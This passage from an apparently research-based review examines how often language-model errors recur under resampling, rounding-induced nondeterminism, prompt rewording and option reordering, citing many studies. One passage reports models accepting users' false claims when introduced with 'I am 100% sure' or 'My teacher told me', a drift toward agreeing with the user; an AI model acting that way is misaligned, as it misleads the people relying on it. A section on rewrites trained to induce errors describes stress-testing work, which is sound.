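An answer with a probability of 0.8 is about ten times more likely to count as a repeated error at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1, even though the model and its preference for that answer are the same. Any figure for the share of a model's errors that recur is therefore incomplete without the temperature and the number of samples.

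Even if 15 draws all give the same wrong answer, other answers could still have a combined probability of up to about 18% at that temperature, at 95% confidence. If the temperature was 0.5 and a single other answer had all of that 18%, its probability at temperature 1 would be about 32%. For some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count as repeated, the right answer may therefore appear after a few more attempts or at a higher temperature.

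This makes it hard to compare their results with those for newer models. The SimpleQA check by Kalai and colleagues took only two answers per question, so an error passed if both answers matched. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 would pass that check 64% of the time, but would appear in all of 15 draws only 4% of the time. Even if the models judged their own consistency correctly, the number of errors that passed is therefore only an upper limit on the number of repeated errors. Researchers also can't use a temperature of 0.5 to test models fixed at 1, such as GPT-5-mini, and a test at 1 will find fewer repeated errors.

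Ten samples, or even four, are enough for a detector because it only has to rank questions by how suspicious they are. Deciding whether a particular error always recurs takes many more samples.

### Confident errors and the 68% figure

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that 68.4% of the errors they resampled produced the same wrong name or other answer again. They drew ten samples at temperature 0.7, leaving out the least likely tokens at each step. This is the most striking figure on recurrence, but it comes from a much-reduced set of errors.

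They had first put 22,267 questions to each of five post-trained models, using greedy decoding. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, whose questions cover facts from Wikidata, many of them obscure. They resampled an error only if the model had given the tokens in the wrong answer a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95, an average that a single very unlikely token pulls down sharply. This left 5% to 16% of all errors, depending on the model.

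For Mistral-7B, the selected errors were about 10.5% of the total, and 68.4% of those recurred, so the experiment shows recurrence for only about 7% of the model's errors. The figure for Qwen3-8B is about 9%. The true shares could be much higher, because Huang and colleagues didn't resample the other errors. For example, a model that always gives the same false answer but varies its phrasing can easily have an average token probability below 0.95.

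They also resampled 1,000 of the selected errors at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Mistral-7B: same error recurs | Mistral-7B: right answer appears | Qwen3-8B: same error recurs | Qwen3-8B: right answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 roughly halves the measured recurrence of errors for Mistral-7B. The right answer appears more often, but this increase is much smaller than the fall in recurrence, so other errors seem to replace most of those that stop recurring.

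It isn't entirely clear what the percentages count, because Huang and colleagues describe 68.4% as a share of errors in one place and as a share of generated answers in another. The selection rule makes the first reading more likely. If an answer has four tokens with an average probability of 0.95, its overall probability is 0.95^4, or 0.81, so at temperature 1 at least 81% of single draws should reproduce it, far more than 44%. But all ten draws would reproduce it only about 13% of the time, and more often for answers with higher probabilities, so 44% is plausible as the share of errors that recur in every draw.

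Huang and colleagues conclude that these errors are "stable representational attractors" rather than accidents of decoding. The resampling adds little support for this, because they chose errors with very high probabilities, and a high-probability answer is bound to recur when sampled. Their results show that the errors didn't come from near-ties between two candidate answers, but not whether the model learned a falsehood or settled on a guess.

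### What changes during post-training

Comparing base and post-trained models is more useful for that question. On the same questions, the five base models each made 38 to 104 such confident errors, while their post-trained versions each made 560 to 2,061. Post-training also increased the number of confident right answers, but by a smaller proportion. Among answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95, the share that were wrong rose from 3–4% before post-training to 11–26% afterwards.

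The figure for base models is close to the 5% or less that calibration predicts. The figure for post-trained models suggests that many of their confident errors began as uncertain guesses, because base models that had firmly learned these falsehoods during pretraining should already have given them with high confidence.

Huang and colleagues also tracked confident errors through the training of Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the intermediate stages. The base model made 63 confident errors, which rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The researchers didn't resample the errors from each stage, so the counts show that confident errors increased but not whether errors became more likely to recur, although recurrence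 should rise with confidence.

Part of the increase comes from the format of the prompt. The base models received two worked examples before each question, while the post-trained models received the question as a chat message. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting, Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, still far above the base model's 63. Changes to the model itself therefore appear to account for much of the difference.

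The exact numbers may be unreliable because the preprint's tables are inconsistent. One lists 1,366 confident errors for the post-trained Mistral-7B, and another lists 1,630. The tables also differ on whether post-training made the model more or less accurate. The models are also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in the largest commercial models.

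The same preprint reports that semantic entropy scored 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones, but Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 on post-trained models. The lower score probably comes from the selected confident answers, among which right and wrong ones are almost equally stable. On an unselected set of questions, disagreement between samples can still expose many errors, even if the model repeats a substantial number of others.

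## Repeating a prompt with random sampling switched off

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. The software may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounding and therefore which of several nearly tied tokens the model picks. This variation is useful for studying errors because the order of addition has nothing to do with the question.

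### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit form keeps about 16, so it can't hold 10^20 + 1, which needs 21. The computer rounds that sum back to 10^20, with this result:

(10^20 + 1) − 10^20 = 0

1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 1

Both lines contain the same three numbers, but in the first one the 1 disappears before the subtraction.

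Language models rarely need such large numbers, but they often use a much coarser format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant digits, and the next number it can hold after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each is less than half the gap and is rounded away, so the total is 1.

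### How other people's requests change the order

A server that runs a model for many users processes several requests together, as a batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. With a large batch, each of the processor's many cores can work through whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add up the partial results. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so two identical requests sent a minute apart can produce slightly different scores.

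Thinking Machines Lab argues that another explanation, which many programmers had accepted, is mostly wrong. Under that explanation, outputs vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order and the software adds their results as they arrive. The lab quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues' preprint. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same result every time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) agrees that adding results in order of arrival is uncommon when modern models generate text. The dispute doesn't affect Yuan and colleagues' measurements, because they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

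Batching can also affect mixture-of-experts models more directly. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that which experts a token uses can depend on the other requests in the batch, partly because each expert has limited capacity.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Suppose a model gives two dates for the Aldermere bridge almost the same score, and the rounding depends on how busy the server is:

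| Server | Score for 1913 (wrong) | Score for 1931 (right) | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8.004 | 8.000 | 1913 |
| Busy | 8.004 | 8.010 | 1931 |

If the two dates together have 90% of the probability, 1913 has about 45.1% on the quiet server and 44.9% on the busy one. This change is too small to notice under random sampling, but it changes which date greedy decoding picks.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state that the top-ranked token changes exactly when a rival gains more on it than the size of its lead. If 1913 has a probability of 0.5 and 1931 has 0.4, the lead in scores is ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. They found that switching TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, between BF16 and another 16-bit format typically changed each score by about 0.026, which would rarely overturn a lead of 0.22.

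They also tested whether flips happen at near-ties. TinyLlama answered 100 school maths problems by greedy decoding in both formats, and the two texts diverged on 59 of them. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16 where the texts diverged. Where the texts agreed, the top token's score at comparable points was typically 5.9 higher than the runner-up's, which made it about 365 times as probable.

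The other 29 flips had leads of at least 0.001. Du and colleagues attribute these flips to rounding errors that built up earlier in the computation, but some may still have been near-ties, because a lead of 0.001 makes one token only 0.1% more probable than the other.

Rounding in a coarse number format can make a near-tie between two words look like a clear lead. Yuan and colleagues report that a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. The six-point lead corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, which is one rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32. If the scores were in that range, BF16 could represent a tie or a six-point lead, but nothing in between.

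### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. After that, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must therefore have diverged from each other later in the text.

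Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, so this flip didn't cause an error. The model probably gave the two continuations almost equal probabilities, rather than giving "New York City" 0.8%, so random sampling would have chosen them about equally often. Under greedy decoding, the split of 992 to 8 depended on how often the server's load produced a rounding difference large enough to reverse the order of the two probabilities. A success rate measured at temperature 0 is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

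The company then replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a reproducible mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

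Reproducible answers take longer to generate. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 in reproducible mode, or 42 after some tuning. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second, because all 11 had to use the slower method. It suggests this slowdown may be why developers mostly use reproducible modes for debugging and verification.

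### How often the change affects accuracy

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much answers vary at temperature 0 in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, with a fixed seed. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs.

They also report how many questions each model got right at least once, got right every time and answered the same way every time. Subtracting these figures from each other gives the number of repeated, shifting and recoverable errors. These are the results for 100 questions in college mathematics, with five worked examples in the prompt:

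| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong, same answer | Always wrong, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 5 | 55 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 44 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 46 | 18 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22 | 63 | 3 | 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3 | 72 | 4 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same mistake all ten times on 55 questions, but it hadn't necessarily learned 55 falsehoods. It repeated its whole answer word for word on 76 questions, whereas GPT-4o never did. Atil and colleagues found that longer answers vary more, and GPT-4o probably wrote longer ones, with more places where a near-tie could change the result. Some questions may also be in the "sometimes right" column because of lucky guesses, since ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

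Rounding may not account for all of this variation. The models ran on servers that Atil and colleagues didn't control, and the software they used to extract the chosen option may have misread some answers. But when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own processors, without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, its output was the same every time, so the variation in the hosted version seems to come from how the server ran the model.

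Length matters most for reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 100-token answer would change about 1% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer would change about 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding to test two reasoning models and two ordinary models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, combining two types of processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes.

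On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16, which is equivalent to fewer than three problems. The standard deviation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, was 1.71 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged at some token.

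Yuan and colleagues then repeated the tests in FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds numbers much more finely. The reasoning model's accuracy on AIME no longer varied, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 answers diverged. This supports the rounding explanation, because the model, the questions and the 12 set-ups were the same as before.

Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between 16-bit formats, its accuracy on 100 maths problems moved only from 27% to 28%, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong. With Llama 3.2 3B, which got about two thirds of the problems right, only 2% of the answers changed this way.

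### Legal questions repeated twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusion each time on questions that divide experts. It used 500 US federal appeals court cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. Each model then reasoned step by step about which party should win, and named that party in response to a second request.

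They put each question to three models 20 times at temperature 0, and called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 verdicts differed from the rest:

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46% |

The true shares are probably higher, because if a model's verdict on a question changes only 1% of the time, 20 calls will miss the change about four times in five. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme couldn't determine why the models differ so much, because the companies don't publish how they run their models. Differences between the servers could explain the gap between Claude and Gemini just as well as differences between the models.

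A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite verdicts from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The verdicts differed because they gave the arguments different weight. In one free-speech case, for example, the verdict depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and each of the three models answered yes in some runs and no in others. The judges disagreed too, so these changes aren't factual errors, but a lawyer who asked only once would see a sound argument and no sign that another run might have produced the opposite one.

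Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 12 expected by chance. The overlap should have been much larger if the difficulty of the cases explained the instability, so most near-ties seem to be specific to a model or to the way its owner runs it.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, whose temperature OpenAI fixes at 1. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28%), a smaller share than for GPT-4o at temperature 0. A model that assigns one verdict a much higher probability can be more consistent with random sampling on than a model with many near-ties between verdicts is with it off.

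### What a flip shows about an error

When a rounding difference changes an answer, the most likely explanation is that two continuations were almost equally likely at some token. Rounding doesn't pick improbable tokens, as random sampling sometimes does, or give the model a hint, as a new wording may. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this explanation with measurements of token probabilities, which varied significantly between runs when they were between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all when they were close to 0 or 1.

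The near-tie may be in the wording that comes before the answer. A model might be equally likely to begin with "The bridge opened in" and "Work on the bridge finished in", then strongly favour 1913 after the first and 1931 after the second. Rounding would decide the opening, and therefore the likely date. To find out which kind of near-tie caused a flip, researchers need the token probabilities at the point where the texts diverge.

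Even a near-tie between the dates themselves wouldn't explain why 1913 was a candidate at all. An answer that never changes is no easier to explain, because at temperature 0 a lead of only 0.22 is enough to make a model answer 1913 nearly every time.

Researchers can't run this test on every model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that a temperature of 0 had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning models, and according to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model either. Where the setting works, it may remove only part of the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used models to grade other models' answers, found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

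Small changes to the prompt seem to change the output more often than rounding does. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct texts in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers altered the prompts, the figures rose to 57% and 27%.

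## Rewording the question or rearranging the prompt

Rewording a question can bring out answers that resampling never would. But unlike a random seed, a new wording, a typing error or a different order of options might be relevant to the question, so researchers have to decide which of these changes a model ought to ignore.

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of facts, each worded in several ways with a blank for the model to fill in. Models of the time often filled the blank differently when only the wording changed. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitals, spacing and the characters between parts of a prompt, and found that this too could change accuracy considerably. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a later study by Mizrahi and colleagues, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing changed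 both the models' scores and which models scored highest.

These studies mostly measured how much a model's average score changes. As with rounding differences, individual answers can change while the average stays the same.

### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Suppose a test has four multiple-choice questions about the Aldermere bridge, and a researcher puts them to a model three times, listing the options in a different order each time. Right answers are in bold:

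| Question | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year it opened | **1931** | 1913 | 1928 |
| Designer | Cole | **Marsh** | **Marsh** |
| Material | **stone** | **stone** | **stone** |
| Length | 120 m | 120 m | 120 m |

The model scores 50% every time, but it changes its answer to two of the four questions and answers only one of the four correctly across all orders.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this "prompt multiplicity" and measure it in two ways. Ambiguity describes a whole test. It is the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers:

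ambiguity = (1/n) × Σ max 1[answer to prompt i ≠ answer to prompt j]

Here n is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The formula takes the maximum over all pairs of prompts, so a question counts if any pair gives different answers. In the example, ambiguity is 2/4, or 50%.

Self-consistency describes a single question. It is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer:

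self-consistency = 1 − Pr[answer to prompt i ≠ answer to prompt j]

For two different orders picked at random, this is 0 for the year, 1/3 for the designer and 1 for the other two questions. Ganesh and colleagues class a question as "randomness" if its self-consistency is below 0.8, even if the model answers it correctly under the standard prompt. At 0.8 or above, they class it as either consistently factual or a consistent error. With 20 prompts, a question can reach 0.8 even if the model answers two of them differently from the rest, so consistent errors are a looser category than repeated errors, which never change.

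They tested 16 open models, released between 2021 and 2024, on eight benchmarks. The models didn't write answers. Instead, the researchers calculated how probable each model found each option, averaged over the option's tokens, and took the most probable option as its choice. This involves no random draw, so apart from rounding, any change in the choice came from the prompt. The table shows accuracy and ambiguity for four of the models on the three main benchmarks:

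| Model | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 23% right, 23% ambiguous | 44% right, 41% ambiguous | 28% right, 50% ambiguous |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% right, 22% ambiguous | 50% right, 47% ambiguous | 35% right, 61% ambiguous |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% right, 18% ambiguous | 53% right, 40% ambiguous | 40% right, 48% ambiguous |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39% right, 17% ambiguous | 48% right, 42% ambiguous | 35% right, 31% ambiguous |

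Rearranging the prompt changed Llama 2 13B Chat's answers to about 60% of the questions in Med-HALT, a medical test, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across orders. Accuracy should be about this stable if the changes are unrelated, because they mostly cancel out. For example, if a model answered each of 6,000 questions in a 10,000-question test correctly in a random 35% of orders, its overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points.

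Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT but changed its answer on only 31% of the questions. This is the paper's most reliable comparison, because both models answered the same questions with the same kind of reordering. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how many of their answers change when the prompt is rearranged.

One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, and the right answer is amoxicillin. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. Its post-trained version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Post-training didn't always make answers more consistent, though. On Med-HALT, ambiguity fell from 48% to 31% between Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version, but rose from 62% to 70% between Llama 2 7B and its chat version.

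### Comparing one benchmark with another

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that errors are mostly consistent on TruthfulQA but much more random on Med-HALT, which suggests that the models may be guessing on Med-HALT. This fits the theory that models repeat the falsehoods they imitate but change their answers when they guess. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the US civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, it answered 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the order of the options.

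But the researchers didn't change the prompts in the same way on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What changed | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of six example questions placed before the real one | 50 |
| Med-HALT | Order of the answer options | 20 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wording, paraphrased by a small model | 10 |

Shuffling the answer options affects the material the model has to choose from, so it is probably a bigger change than reordering six unrelated examples. The models may therefore have seemed more random on Med-HALT because of the shuffling, not because of what they knew about medicine. Applying the same change to both tests would help settle this. The Wiki-FACTOR results are also weaker evidence because nobody checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

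The number of prompt versions also matters, because one changed answer is enough to make a question ambiguous. If each new prompt had a 2% chance of changing a model's usual answer, about 18% of questions would be ambiguous with 10 prompts, 33% with 20 and 64% with 50. But this can't explain the contrast between the two benchmarks, since TruthfulQA had the most versions and the lowest ambiguity.

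A model can also make consistent errors without having learned anything false. FEVER, another of the eight benchmarks, tests whether a model can tell true claims from false ones. BLOOM 7.1B got 50.03% of the claims right and changed its verdict on only 0.6% when the researchers swapped the example claims in the prompt. Most likely it gave the same verdict on nearly every claim and was right about half the time, so its errors would count as consistent. GPT-J, an older model, was also right about half the time (51%) on a similar test called TrueFalse, but over 50 prompts it changed its verdict at least once on every statement.

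### Which changes are trivial

Answers can also look random when they aren't. Suppose a model chooses the first option whenever it doesn't know the answer. Shuffling the options then changes its answer, even though their order predicts each of these choices perfectly. Counting how often the model chooses each position would reveal this stable mechanism, but measuring ambiguity or self-consistency would not, because those measures compare only the content of the answers.

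A preference for certain positions would also leave accuracy almost unchanged. A model that always chose the first of five options would score about 20% in any random order. Ten of the 16 models scored 28 or 29% on Med-HALT, not far above guessing, so such a preference could explain many of their changed answers. Ganesh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the order of options affects models' choices.

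A weak preference changes the answer only when two candidates have close scores. In the bridge example, 1913 leads 1931 by only about 0.22. If being listed first added 0.3 to an option's score, the model would answer 1931 when that date came first and 1913 otherwise. With a lead of 2, the order would not change the answer. The flip therefore depends on both a near-tie and a stable preference.

Other changes leave the question intact but aren't trivial. *Phare* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, includes a test of how well models refute false claims. According to the news site The Decoder, introducing a false claim with "I am 100% sure that..." or "My teacher told me that..." reduced some models' performance by up to 15%. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B were among the most affected, while Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick were much less affected.

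People who say they are certain are sometimes right, and a teacher's word is some evidence, so it isn't obvious that a model should ignore such phrases completely. Contradicting a confident person also risks offending them, and a model may have learned to avoid it from human writing or from graders who preferred agreeable answers. The effect is consistently towards agreeing with the user, which a near-tie between answers wouldn't produce by itself.

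The Decoder reports that asking for a short answer reduced some models' resistance to hallucination by up to 20%, apparently because refuting a false claim often takes more words than accepting it. Neither change is strictly a rewording, since the first adds information and the second changes the task. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

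### What error detectors respond to

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether error detectors respond to wrong answers or merely to unstable ones. They used four scores:

- the average probability of the tokens in the chosen option
- how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options
- how similar the model's internal representation of the question is to that of the question plus the answer
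- the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct

They call the last one SelfCheck, after the resampling method of Manakul and colleagues, but their version involves no resampling.

For each of the 16 models, they calculated the average score for right answers and for wrong ones. They then used a Wilcoxon test to see whether the 16 differences tended to go in the same direction. They did the same for questions the model answered consistently and questions it didn't. With four scores and three benchmarks, this made 12 tests of each kind.

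Consistent and inconsistent questions differed significantly (p below 0.05) in 11 of the 12 tests, but right and wrong answers did in only six. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent questions, and none did between right and wrong answers. This agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors resemble right answers in ways other than being stable.

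Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that these techniques "detect consistency, not correctness" is too strong, because half of the correctness tests found a difference. A p-value also shows only how reliably the averages differ across models, not how well a score picks out individual errors. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may have hidden some of the scores' predictive power.

### How much of the variation comes from grading

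Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have greatly exaggerated prompt sensitivity by grading answers too rigidly. One common automatic grader counts shared words, so it gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the answer key has "50 years". Others compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of grading a written reply. If a new prompt leads a model to word the same right answer differently, these graders may mark it wrong.

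One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. Where a conventional grader was available, the study compared its results with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used to judge whether each reply matched the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional grading, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

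The older Llama 2 7B showed a similar reduction, from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the improvement doesn't come from newer models being steadier. It doesn't require a model as judge either, since both grading methods found little variation on a set of maths problems where the conventional grader could recognise equivalent expressions. Reports of accuracy changing by tens of points when only the format changes are therefore suspect unless the researchers also checked the written answers.

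The objection works much better for average scores than for individual questions. To validate the judge, three people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. These are the shares of questions on which all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong:

| Benchmark | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
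| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have a minimal effect. But on 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even when people did the grading. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, this happened on almost half.

More answers than verdicts probably changed, because a switch from one wrong answer to another leaves the verdict the same. The templates also did not reword the questions. For SimpleQA, they only added a sentence before the question, such as an invitation to "channel your inner detective". The 88% for that benchmark therefore shows that irrelevant introductions rarely change whether an answer is right, but it does not measure the effect of paraphrasing the question.

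Ganesh and colleagues used the kind of probability-based scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. This scoring probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because rigid grading typically makes average accuracy swing, and the averages Ganesh and colleagues found barely moved. It may explain some individual flips, since the option with the highest probability isn't always the one a model would give in a written reply.

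### Right answers lost and wrong answers recovered

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, looked for wordings that cause errors. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite factual questions, rewarding it when the rewrite made another model answer wrongly. A rewrite earned nothing if a judge, DeepSeek-V3, decided that its meaning had changed. They then tested eight models on rewrites of questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. The table shows how many of those right answers four of the models lost:

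| Model | SimpleQuestions: one rewrite | SimpleQuestions: any of five | TruthfulQA: one rewrite | TruthfulQA: any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 71% | 55% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 74% | 46% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 50% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 26% | 6% | 15% |

If GPT-5 had a 10% chance of failing on each rewrite of a SimpleQuestions question, and these failures were independent, it would have failed on at least one of five rewrites for about 41% of the questions. The actual figure was 26%, so the failures were concentrated on certain questions. This suggests that GPT-5 answers most of these questions reliably, but that a minority can go wrong under several different wordings.

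Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures than this, because the rewriting model's instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, and its training rewarded rewrites that caused failures. Some rewrites may also have changed the question. In a check of 100 questions, human annotators accepted 83% of first rewrites as equivalent, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% on the full set. A third benchmark, PopQA, required an exact match with the answer key, so the objection about rigid grading applies to its results.

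Yu and colleagues also did not ask the original questions again for comparison. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly once, and some of those answers may have been lucky. They tried to rule this out by using the temperature setting to turn off random sampling, but that setting has no effect on OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 might therefore have lost some of their right answers even without any rewording.

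Starting from right answers means that the only possible change is for the worse. Another of their experiments shows changes in both directions. They put up to eight paraphrases of each SimpleQuestions item to Qwen3-8B, and later repeated the test on a copy of the model that they had trained further on difficult rewrites paired with the right answers. These are the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the paraphraser:

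| Measure | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions answered correctly | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Right under every wording | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Right under at least one wording | 42.0% | 36.0% |

With a typical wording, then, the original model answered about 22% of the questions correctly. About 16 of those 22 percentage points came from questions that it got wrong in at least one other wording. It also got about 20% of all the questions wrong in the typical wording but right in at least one other. Because these potential losses and gains are similar in size, average accuracy can hide much of the change. These figures don't show whether the model knew the facts that it got right only in another wording.

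Further training made the model much more consistent and somewhat more accurate, but the share of questions it got wrong under every wording also rose, from 58% to 64%. The model seems to have settled on wrong answers to some questions that it had previously gotten right some of the time. This resembles the narrowing that post-training can produce. Training a model for consistency can therefore turn recoverable errors into ones that no tested wording corrects.

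### Typos, padding and paraphrase in commercial models

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and asked each model for the letter of the right option. For each group of changes, the table shows how far accuracy fell under the most harmful one, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks:

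| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Padding hurt the commercial models far less than it hurt Llama, but damaged words hurt all three. These figures are for the worst change in each group, so a typical typo does less harm. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about two points. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, and Romanou and colleagues expect it to do better with more reasoning.

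If typos only changed the answer when two options were nearly tied, they would correct about as many answers as they spoiled, and average accuracy would hardly change. A clear fall in accuracy suggests that typos make the question harder to interpret, perhaps because a misspelt word reaches the model as different tokens. Padding has a more random effect, at least on Claude Opus 4.5. Its most harmful form lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, but its most helpful form raised accuracy about 1.5 points above that of the clean prompt, even though the added characters meant nothing.

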